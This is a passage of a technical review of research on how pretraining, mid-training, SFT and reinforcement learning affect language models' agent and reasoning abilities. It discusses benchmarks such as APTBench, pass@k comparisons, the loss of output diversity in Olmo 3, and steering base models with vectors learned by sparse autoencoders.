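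These are different models rather than checkpoints from one training run, so comparing them shows little about how scores change during training. DeepSeek-V3 and its successor V3.1 are the closest to a before-and-after pair. The software average barely changed between them, while the research average rose by five points. Nearly all of that rise came from comparing whole reports and checking citations, tasks with prompts of at least 32,000 tokens, so V3.1 may simply be better at reading long text.

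Qin and colleagues report that APTBench scores correlate strongly with the post-trained models' results on SWE-bench Verified, while scores on MMLU and standard mathematics and code tests correlate weakly. The comparison is not quite fair, because some models in the second group, used for MMLU and the standard tests, have no public base version and so are missing from the APTBench group. Each group is also small, and the models' developers post-trained them differently. APTBench's questions on research tasks are compared only with a coding benchmark. APTBench looks useful for choosing between finished base models, but these results do not show that a rising score during one training run predicts a better agent.

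### Training on the way programmers work

Mid-training experiments give stronger evidence about causes because the developer chooses the training data. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes one for software agents, starting from Qwen2.5 base models of 32B and 72B. It argues that finished code shows what a programmer changed but not how they found the right place to change it, so the developers trained on two kinds of record that keep more of the process.

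The first kind, called contextually-native trajectories, are reconstructed from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project along with the discussion around them. Each one presents the problem, the full contents of the files that needed changing, a summary written by a language model, and then the edits in order. It reads like the work of an agent that finds the files, studies them and edits them. But the reconstruction takes its list of files from the final change, so it contains no failed searches. These records total 68.6 billion tokens, including 41.9 billion from Python projects.

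The second kind, environmentally-native trajectories, consists of recordings of a real agent. The developers had GLM-4.6 work in running copies of software projects and recorded its commands, the error messages and the test results. They kept about 18,500 attempts that passed the tests and 55,500 that failed, and repeated the successful ones three times. With those repeats, this part has 4.5 billion tokens, which brings the total to 73.1 billion.

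After mid-training, they applied SFT with one of two datasets. The weaker is a public set of agent trajectories called SWE-smith. The stronger consists of the successful GLM-4.6 attempts. This table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems that each version solved:

| Mid-training data | SFT data | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weaker | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| All pull requests | Weaker | 39.5 | 46.4 |
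| None | Stronger | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Python pull requests | Stronger | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| Python pull requests and agent recordings | Stronger | 53.6 | 57.8 |
| All pull requests | Stronger | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| All pull requests and agent recordings | Stronger | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| Agent recordings | None | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| Python pull requests and agent recordings | None | 49.9 | 54.8 |

The benefit of mid-training depends heavily on the SFT that follows it. For the 72B model, training on the pull requests adds 8.4 points when followed by the weaker SFT but only 1.6 when followed by the stronger. The Python pull requests alone, despite their 41.9 billion tokens, add nothing at either model size when the stronger SFT follows. The headline scores of 56.1 and 58.5 are 3.1 and 1.9 points higher than the stronger SFT alone achieves. With 500 test problems and one training run for each version, gains that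 small could easily be partly luck.

The last row is the best evidence that a model can be a working agent before post-training. With mid-training but no SFT, the 72B model solves 54.8% of the problems, close to the 56.6% it reaches with the stronger SFT and no mid-training. However, the mid-training data included the successful attempts that make up the stronger SFT set, so the result is weaker evidence of what ordinary pretraining provides.

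It also isn't clear how much of the improvement is specific to agents. Mid-training on the Python pull requests and agent recordings raised the 32B model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, from 58.2 to 81.4, so some of the gain on SWE-bench probably comes from better general programming ability. The experiments don't include a model trained on the same amount of ordinary code, which would help to settle this. They do include Kimi-Dev, an earlier recipe that taught skills such as finding and editing files separately. Kimi-Dev used about 150 billion mid-training tokens and scored about 46.0 after the weaker SFT. The 72B model trained on pull requests scored 46.4 with less than half as many tokens, which suggests that keeping the steps together is more efficient.

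*daVinci-Dev* also tested step checkpoints during mid-training, which is rarer. On the mixture of Python pull requests and agent recordings, scores at both model sizes rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, with no sudden jump. The developers conclude that more data would bring further gains. However, the learning rate fell over the same period, and lowering it often improves a model by itself, so some of the improvement may not have come from the extra data.

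### Two other recipes

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, applied a similar idea to web research. The Alibaba team made AgentFounder by training a 30B Qwen3 base model on about 300 billion more tokens. Much of the data could be generated without running any tools. For some examples, a language model read a question and wrote only a plan and a first tool call. For others, the team took an existing trajectory, added alternative actions at each step, shuffled the options, and recorded which one the agent chose, followed by the real tool result. These examples end with a verdict on whether the attempt succeeded.

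In their most useful experiment, they fine-tuned both the original base model and the agent-trained one on the same three SFT datasets. BrowseComp contains hard web-research questions, and GAIA tests more general assistant tasks.

| SFT dataset | BrowseComp, original base | BrowseComp, agent-trained base | GAIA, original base | GAIA, agent-trained base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9 | 31.4 | 67.0 | 72.8 |
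| B | 28.6 | 39.9 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| C | 24.5 | 38.8 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

The agent-trained base scores higher than the original base in every comparison. On BrowseComp, its lead ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 points depending on the SFT data. Dataset C gives worse results than dataset A on the original base but much better results on the agent-trained one, so a developer who compared SFT datasets on only one base could pick the wrong dataset for the other. The GAIA gains are less convincing because they come from 103 questions, and the largest gain is only six questions.

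More data may not have been the main reason for these gains. In a smaller run, 50 billion tokens of plans and reasoning gave 31.4 on BrowseComp and 72.8 on GAIA after SFT with dataset A, the same as the full agent-trained base. As with *daVinci-Dev*, no comparison model had the same amount of extra training on ordinary text.

*Youtu-LLM* (2025) presents a new model trained partly on agent data. The model has just under two billion weights and comes from Tencent, whose Youtu Lab also worked on APTBench. It was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, including 200 billion of agent data: 70 billion for code, 60 billion for web research, 25 billion for tool use and planning, 20 billion for mathematics, and 25 billion of reasoning rewritten into sections for analysis, plan, action, reflection and summary.

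The developers report that the model beats others of its size on agent benchmarks and rivals some much larger ones. This weakens APTBench's suggestion that a model so small can't acquire such skills, since Qwen3-1.7B is only slightly smaller. But comparisons with other companies' models can't show how much of the advantage comes from the agent data, which is less than 2% of the total. The rewritten reasoning also makes the model's plans harder to interpret, because a base model trained on billions of tokens of text with labelled plan sections will readily write a plan, whether or not it uses that plan.

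The three recipes treat failures differently, which affects what a base model could learn from them. *daVinci-Dev* includes failed attempts as they happened. Su and colleagues add a verdict at the end. *Youtu-LLM* adds an explanation of what went wrong to failed research attempts. It cuts failed coding attempts short after the first important edit or test and replaces that step with a new one. All three show the model mistakes before post-training, so an agent that recovers from errors after SFT may have first seen recovery earlier.

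### A controlled experiment on small models

With real models, nobody can be sure what the base model already knew. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating all the training data themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and the same calculation can appear as a story about a zoo or a school. An answer counts as correct only if every intermediate step and the final result are right.

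In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 examples from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems like those in pretraining, it improved first-attempt accuracy but not pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, but the gains were reliable only when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were mostly too hard to learn from, as expected with GRPO when every attempt fails.

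Another experiment tested how much preparation the model needs. Pretraining included one kind of story at every difficulty, and a second kind only in problems with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, with up to 20 operations. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model did not learn to solve harder problems of that kind. At 1%, it did, even with 20 operations. Before reinforcement learning, all three base models would have looked equally incapable on the harder problems, although only the one with 1% was ready to learn them.

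They also compared ways to divide a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning, with both stages using problems with 11 to 14 operations. They estimated that one reinforcement learning problem with six attempts uses as much computing as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. Devoting 20% of the computing to reinforcement learning gave the best first attempts at that difficulty. Devoting 80% was better for problems with 15 to 20 operations, where combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. Mid-training seems to have given the model enough partial successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

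This experiment gives the clearest causal evidence of the studies here, but it used tiny models doing arithmetic without tools. The 1% threshold in particular is unlikely to carry over to large models, which may learn the same skill from many kinds of text. The experiment shows that earlier training can determine what later training achieves, but not how much it does so in real agents.

### Recognising, acting and preparing

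A good APTBench score is weak evidence of agent ability, because a model can pick the right action from a list without being likely to produce it unprompted. Suppose a base model would write the right next action 2% of the time, and each of the five wrong options even less often. If it picked the likeliest option, it would answer the question correctly every time, but when left to act it would do something else 98% of the time. The scores show a gap of this kind, with DeepSeek-V3.1 choosing the right setup plan 90% of the time but writing the right next command only 42% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which marks a command wrong if it differs from the expected one, even if it would work just as well.

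Each question also starts partway through a successful trajectory. A real agent has to continue from its own mistakes, and an early one can lead to situations that no successful trajectory contains. Training can also make the questions a less reliable measure. AgentFounder's data includes long passages in which an agent picks from a list of options, so a model trained on it could improve more at multiple-choice questions than at acting.

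A low score before SFT can be just as misleading. *daVinci-Dev* reports that its models could work as agents without SFT only if mid-training included the agent recordings. A model trained on pull requests alone therefore appears to have no agent ability. After the weaker SFT, the 72B version solves 46.4% of problems, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute all of that to SFT. The same SFT on the original base reaches only 38.0%, so 8.4 points depend on the mid-training on pull requests, whose effect did not show until SFT taught the model how to act.

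Separating these explanations takes a few specific checkpoints:

| Question | Checkpoints to compare |
|---|---|
| Did mid-training prepare the model for SFT? | The base model before and after mid-training, and both again after identical SFT |
| Was agent data responsible, or just more training? | Two models with equal amounts of mid-training, one on agent data and one on ordinary code or text, both followed by identical SFT |
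| When did the preparation happen? | Step checkpoints from mid-training, each followed by the same short SFT |
| Did SFT teach the skill or only the format? | Early step checkpoints from SFT, starting from prepared and unprepared base models |
| Can the model act as well as recognise a good action? | The same checkpoints on three tests: choosing the next action, writing it, and completing the whole task |

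*daVinci-Dev* and Su and colleagues cover much of the first row. The second row is the most important gap, and filling it would take the most compute because it means repeating all of mid-training. The third and fourth rows need only short SFT runs. If preparation matters, a prepared model should reach a given score in fewer SFT steps than an unprepared one, even if the unprepared model eventually catches up.

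Olmo 3 allows a first test that takes little compute, because its function-calling data starts only in Instruct SFT and its earlier step checkpoints are public. If APTBench scores rise steadily through those checkpoints, the models are learning to recognise good actions without function-calling examples. Running the same short SFT from several of those checkpoints would then show whether the ones that recognise good actions best also become the best agents.

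## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning or draws it out

Reinforcement learning could teach a model new ways to reason, or it could make the model use its existing ones more often. An ordinary benchmark can't distinguish between these because it counts one answer per problem. A model that goes from solving a problem in 2 of 100 attempts to solving it in 90 is much more useful, but it could already solve the problem occasionally before the training.

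In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each problem before and after RLVR to test whether the training adds reasoning or draws it out. They concluded that current RLVR draws out reasoning the base model already has, and often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, and other researchers have since disputed its conclusion.

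### Counting success over many attempts

Yue and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They sampled $n$ attempts at each problem, counted the number $c$ that were right, and used a standard estimator:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right. Of the 252 ways to pick five attempts, 56 contain no right answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. When $k$ equals $n$, the formula gives 1 if any attempt was right and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, so the curve is least precise at its right-hand end, which matters most to their argument.

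A made-up benchmark of two problems shows how training can raise one end of the curve and lower the other. The base model has a 0.10 chance of solving the first problem and a 0.02 chance of solving the second. After reinforcement learning, those chances are 0.90 and 0.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
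| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, and the base model overtakes it at the fourteenth. GRPO could plausibly produce this outcome. With groups of eight attempts, the first problem has at least one success in 57% of groups at the start of training, but the second does in only 15%. Most updates therefore favour whatever works on the first problem, even if it makes the solution to the second less likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a similar explanation. It argues that standard RLVR stays within the base model's limits because problems just beyond them provide no successful attempts to reinforce, and that a curriculum, which controls the order of training problems, can extend those limits.

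Pass@256 can fall even when the model can still produce a solution. If the trained model's chance on the second problem were 0.001 instead of 0, its average would be 0.61 at 256 attempts and back to about 1.00 at 10,000. Sampling settings can also hide a solution. Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. If training pushes a necessary token out of that set, no number of attempts will produce it, even though the model still gives it some probability.

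### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, with no SFT in between. For programming and problems that include images, they started from models that had already had some post-training. They gave the base models no worked examples, so that any success would come from the model rather than the prompt.

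The RL-trained models scored higher with few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and usually passed them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a contest with 30 problems, one RL-trained model started almost 30 points ahead of its base model but fell behind as attempts increased.

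The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. The 7B base model solved 23 of the AIME problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO themselves and tested checkpoints from three training steps. The scores are the percentages of problems solved from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

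| GRPO step | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy came before most of the loss in coverage, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. By step 150, first-attempt accuracy on new problems had risen by 14.9 of its eventual 18.1 points, while coverage had fallen by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, first-attempt accuracy rose another 3.2 points and coverage fell another 4.4. First-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose another 16.4 points over the same steps, so the model was increasingly fitting those problems. Comparing only the base model with step 450 would make the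 gain and the loss seem to happen together.

The results at step 150 are also less unfavorable to reinforcement learning than the paper's summary, which describes base models as consistently ahead at large k. Yue and colleagues compared GRPO with five other algorithms on the same model. At 256 attempts, the models trained with three of the six algorithms beat the base model on the new problems, by at most 0.6 points, and all six trained models beat it on MATH500, an easier test. Those differences are too small to show that reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but they don't show that it narrowed that range either.

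Some of the loss occurs because RL-trained models tend to give less varied answers. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped slightly.

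Distillation, which is SFT on the reasoning of a stronger model, gave a different result. A 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's thinking traces stayed well above its base model along the whole curve. This makes sense because the traces can contain solutions that the smaller model would never have found, whereas a model trained with RLVR learns only from its own attempts.

### Olmo 3 loses most of its variety before reinforcement learning

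If reinforcement learning narrowed models by itself, the narrowing should show up at that stage in a full training sequence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tested this on the three branches of Olmo 3 7B in April 2026. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from school mathematics to fiction. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how far apart the vectors were. These are the averages as a share of the base model's diversity:

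| Checkpoint | Made from | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | Base | 38% |
| Think DPO | Think SFT | 34% |
| Think | Think DPO | 38% |
| Instruct SFT | Think SFT | 62% |
| Instruct DPO | Instruct SFT | 39% |
| Instruct | Instruct DPO | 34% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | Base | 93% |

The biggest drop in diversity comes from Think SFT, which trained on text written by two teacher models. Instruct SFT starts from that checkpoint and recovers some diversity, probably because its data came from more sources. DPO then removes most of that gain. Reinforcement learning changes average diversity by five points or less on both branches, but its effect is larger on some tasks. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, it cut the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

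RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these models also improved very little on the tests. The base model got 56.0% on GSM8K, and the six RL-Zero models got between 49.8% and 61.0%, compared with about 93% for Think. Even the model that Ai2 trained longest on mathematics got only 55.2%. The test prompts may not have suited the RL-Zero models, but whatever the reason for the low scores, a model that answers much as it did before will naturally keep its variety.

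Suppressing the final Think model's written chain of thought lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points but barely changed its diversity, which went from 0.051 to 0.052. The paper concludes that the narrowing is in the weights and that removing the reasoning doesn't undo it. That conclusion holds for mathematics and code but not for summarisation. On summaries of Reddit posts, the model's diversity doubled from 0.161 with reasoning to 0.323 without it, close to the base model's 0.353. Summary quality fell sharply on at least one summarisation task, so some of the recovered variety may be bad summaries.

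A drop in diversity can be harmless, because a model also becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the drop remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 83% remained. They measured only final answers, so a model that reached the same answer by several lines of reasoning would still score low on diversity.

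In their results, the ranking of two finished models also reverses on HumanEval when the models get more tries. Think leads Instruct by 87.7% to 81.2% on the first attempt, but Instruct leads by 98.2% to 95.7% with 16 attempts.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A base model's success at large k may include lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 64% of the time. Models do better than random guessing because they can rule out many numbers.

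*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replaces pass@k with CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, on five mathematics benchmarks. An 8B language model checks each solution several times, and the paper reports separate results for requiring one, a majority or all of the checks to pass. The paper argues that RLVR does improve reasoning, and that ordinary pass@k hides this by giving the base model credit for correct answers with flawed reasoning. The weak point is the 8B judge, which may miss errors or be biased towards the tidier style of an RL-trained model. Comparing results across the three rules shows how much its verdicts vary but can't reveal an error that it makes every time.

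Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem and read solutions by hand. On the hardest GSM8K problems each model could solve, those with a success rate below 5%, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On similarly hard AIME problems, the figures were five of six and four of six. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains everything, but they cover few problems. The curves also crossed on programming problems, which is better evidence because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

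One of the base model's solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct shows how hard it is to judge whether the reasoning is sound. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model first gets a negative number, rejects it as impossible and starts again. Its last attempt uses a valid equation and reaches the right answer, 73, despite two arithmetic errors. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024 and gets 805 instead of 905 for another sum, but the errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other. A strict judge would reject this solution, while a lenient one would say that the model clearly had the right method.

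In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) report that reasoning can get worse even as answers improve. They trained several models with reinforcement learning on programming questions, GSM8K and common-sense questions. Reasoning length rose with accuracy, peaked, and then fell while accuracy levelled off. After training, the models kept their accuracy with reasoning switched off. The share of correct reasoning traces fell during training, partly because a trace had to include every step to count as correct, so a model that learned to skip obvious steps would score worse. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also began to fall once the reasoning started to shrink.

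Singh and colleagues compare this with a theory of human learning in which a skill first takes conscious effort and later becomes automatic. Their evidence for the sequence is weak. They trained for 100 iterations and say they measured every 50 steps, which would give about three points per run, too few to locate a rise, a peak and a fall. They show the results only as plots, and the models named in the results don't match those in the description of the experiment. Olmo 3 Think also behaves differently, losing 18 points on GSM8K without its reasoning. Training on one narrow task may let a model absorb the steps in a way that broad training does not, but a careful test would need many more checkpoints.

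### The "aha moment" and random rewards

The idea that reinforcement learning creates new reasoning comes in large part from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek described the model in January 2025, having trained it by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. It reported an "aha moment" partway through training, when the model began to stop, reconsider its approach and try again. Many readers took this as self-reflection emerging from rewards alone.

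Yue and colleagues cite three later studies from early 2025, including one by Liu and colleagues, that trace reflection in RL-trained models back to their base models. The base model that flagged its negative number of residents is an example. The "aha moment" is therefore poor evidence of when reflection first appeared. Finding that out would require running the same test on the base model and its earlier checkpoints. Reinforcement learning may still make reflection much more frequent and teach a model when it helps, which could greatly affect accuracy.

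Several groups reported in 2025 that some Qwen models improved on mathematics tests even when training assigned rewards at random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the models can't have learned mathematics from them. The training may have strengthened a useful habit that was already common, such as writing out steps or giving answers in the expected format. It may also have brought out answers that the models had memorised. A gain from rewards for correct answers is therefore not enough to show that a model learned from being right. To test that, an experimenter has to repeat the training with random rewards and compare the gains.

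This doubt affects both sides of the pass@k debate. If Qwen2.5's training data included the 2024 AIME problems, which had been online for months when Alibaba released it, the base model could recall an answer once in a few hundred attempts without solving the problem, which would inflate its score at large k. But Yue and colleagues also found the crossing with Llama and on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, which are less likely to have been in the training data.

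Olmo 3 RL-Zero is better for testing this because anyone can search the data used to train its base model. If a test question appears nowhere in that data, copying can't explain a correct answer to it. However, a search for matching text will miss paraphrases and translations, and it can't show whether training improved reasoning or only answer format. Karouzos and colleagues searched four of Ai2's post-training datasets for 13-token sequences from their 15 tests. Nine tests had an overlap of at most 2%, while the other six, which include HumanEval and two sets of mathematics problems, had between 7% and 30%. They did not search the pretraining or mid-training data, from which a base model would have memorised answers.

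### Longer training and new combinations

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model overtake its base. The best-known claim that it does comes from ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project. ProRL trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks and reported that it solved some problems that its starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. The step checkpoints in the table above show the opposite trend, but that run had only 2,000 training problems, all in mathematics. Repeating a small set of problems for longer is likely to narrow a model, so the results may differ more because of task variety than because of the number of steps.

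Other replies ask whether reinforcement learning can combine skills that the model already has. A new combination could count as new reasoning even if every part of it is old. Here the experiments disagree:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trains models on separate mathematical skills and tests them on problems that need two together. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeds 69%, but in almost all cases the models fail when they have to integrate them. On problems that require a new strategy, accuracy stays near zero in most settings.
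- *Select and Improve* (2026) uses chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When SFT includes some two-part chains, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brings large gains. When SFT includes only single problems, the same training brings none, although the model can do each part.
- Yuan and colleagues, whose 2025 result *Select and Improve* discusses, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it already has the individual ones.
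- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

The first and last results concern what the model practises. Drilling parts separately gives it no reward for joining them, so it isn't surprising that joining doesn't improve. *Select and Improve* is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues, because its model did practise on combined problems and still failed to learn without earlier examples. The starting success rate may explain this. A model that solves each part 90% of the time but hardly ever passes a result from one part to the next would fail nearly every chain, and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. A few two-part examples would raise its success rate above zero. Zhang, Neubig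 and Yue saw a similar threshold in their small arithmetic models, which needed some earlier exposure to a kind of problem before reinforcement learning could build on it. If this is right, the results differ mostly because the starting models succeeded at different rates, which could be measured before training by running pass@k on each starting checkpoint.

### The same test on agents

Reinforcement learning has more to combine in agents, because each action depends on what earlier ones returned. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds if each may use up to T rounds of tool use. T matters because some questions can't be answered in one round. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the director's name and then for the person,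 and even a thousand attempts with one search each don't make up for the missing second search.

Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained on the same 200 questions, one with SFT and the other with GRPO. Each agent could search ten paragraphs per question. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts of up to five rounds each.

| Problem type | Start | After SFT | After GRPO | Gained by GRPO | Lost by GRPO |
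|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do on the dependent searches. They also report that the gap grew with more attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues saw in mathematics. However, the gap at 64 attempts is four problems, with five gained and one lost. If the starting model solves a problem 2% of the time, it will still fail all 64 attempts 27% of the time, so some of the five gained problems may have been solvable before. Although the training included no mathematics, the model also gained three mathematics problems and lost three, which gives a sense of the noise. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to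 one would occur about 22% of the time.

The comparison with SFT is stronger. On dependent searches, the GRPO model solved nine problems that the SFT model didn't, and the SFT model solved one that the GRPO model didn't. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, because both models trained on the same questions. But the models trained on different text. The SFT model imitated 200 trajectories built from the dataset's annotations, while the GRPO model learned from thousands of its own attempts. Stiff or repetitive examples could have lowered the SFT model's performance, which would also explain why SFT hurt here when distillation from DeepSeek-R1 helped in the earlier experiment.

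*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) runs the comparison on four tasks: writing programs with test feedback, calling functions, querying databases and crossing a grid of ice without falling in. On all four, the RL-trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. When each attempt was limited to a few turns, their lead shrank, and on some tasks they fell behind.

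To find out why, the researchers put Qwen3-4B and its GRPO-trained version in identical situations and scored 16 possible next actions from each. The trained model chose better than the original in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those on the ice. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. From those positions, the trained model also finished the task more often, in 38.5% of programming attempts compared with 22.9% for the original, and in 51.3% compared with 38.6% on the ice. In programming, whole-task success rose during training by 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average score per step fell by 0.097. The agent had learned to recover from errors more than to avoid them, and recovering takes extra turns.

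Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the starting model was to produce the trained model's outputs. The likelihoods it assigned to the trained model's individual actions overlapped heavily with those it assigned to its own, but it gave whole successful trajectories far less probability than the trained model did. Small differences per step compound, as in the earlier 20-step example. A model that takes each correct action half the time would finish such a task about once in a million attempts, while one that takes each correct action 90% of the time would finish it in 12% of attempts. In a test with 256 attempts, the trained agent would solve a task that the starting model almost never solves, even though the starting model takes each correct action half the time.

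Both agent studies started from models that had already been post-trained, so they show what reinforcement learning added to those models, not what it would add to a base model. The skills reinforcement learning combined could have come from pretraining or from the developers' earlier SFT and reinforcement learning. Separating those sources would require running the same pass@(k,T) test on a public base model, on the final checkpoint of each later post-training stage, and on the checkpoints of an agentic RL run.

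## Reasoning and planning inside the model before and after post-training

Sampling many answers shows what a model can write, but not how the model produces them. To study this, researchers use model diffing, in which they compare the activations or weights of a base model with those of its trained successor to try to work out what training changed. If training mostly reuses existing mechanisms, the base model should already contain something like the signals its successor uses to check a result, switch approaches or plan for a later word.

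In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could make base models reason like thinking models without changing the base models' weights. They call any model that writes long reasoning before its answer a "thinking model".

### Sorting sentences into kinds of reasoning

Venhoff and colleagues first had thinking models answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, which produced 430,122 sentences of reasoning. They averaged each sentence's activations into one vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of directions, often called features, and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. Researchers usually allow many thousands of features so that each can represent a narrow concept. Venhoff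 and colleagues allowed between 5 and 50, and at most three per sentence, which forces the autoencoder to sort sentences into broad categories.

A language model then read examples from each category and gave it a name, such as "Arithmetic Computation", "Problem Restatement" or "Metacognitive Self-Prompts". Other language models graded how distinct and recognisable the categories were. Based on the scores, 10 to 20 categories seemed to be enough.

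The categories seem fairly stable. For a 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers retrained one autoencoder five times, and on average 93% of its features matched between runs. A person also named the 15 categories without seeing the language model's labels, and the two sets of names agreed at least partly on 14. The person tended to name the subject ("Calculate physical properties") where the language model named a function ("Applying Known Formulas"), so some categories may reflect topics as much as kinds of reasoning.

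### Steering the base model

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it generates text. To find a vector for each category, Venhoff and colleagues collected a thinking model's sentences from that category, along with the text leading up to them. They added the vector to the base model a little over a third of the way through its layers, and adjusted it until the thinking model's sentence became more likely and the base model's own continuation less likely. They also trained a general "bias" vector on random stretches of reasoning, to capture habits such as writing in the first person.

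The resulting hybrid writes one token at a time:

1. The thinking model reads the text so far, and the autoencoder finds the strongest category in its activations.
2. The software adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, trying several strengths and several spans of recent tokens. Each setting produces a candidate for the next token.
3. The thinking model scores the candidates, and the one it considers most likely goes into the text.

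On average, only 6.5% to 21.5% of tokens are steered, depending on the models and the test. The table gives the 2025 results on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH500). The share recovered is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the thinking model's gain.

| Base model | Thinking model | GSM8K: base, hybrid, thinking | Recovered | MATH500: base, hybrid, thinking | Recovered |
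|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.8, 80.8, 80.8 | No gap | 66.2, 68.4, 78.6 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.8, 63.4, 83.4 | 56% | 27.8, 29.6, 79.8 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.8, 93.0, 94.2 | 65% | 59.1, 74.6, 85.7 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.6, 94.4, 94.8 | 82% | 59.4, 74.6, 86.0 | 57% |
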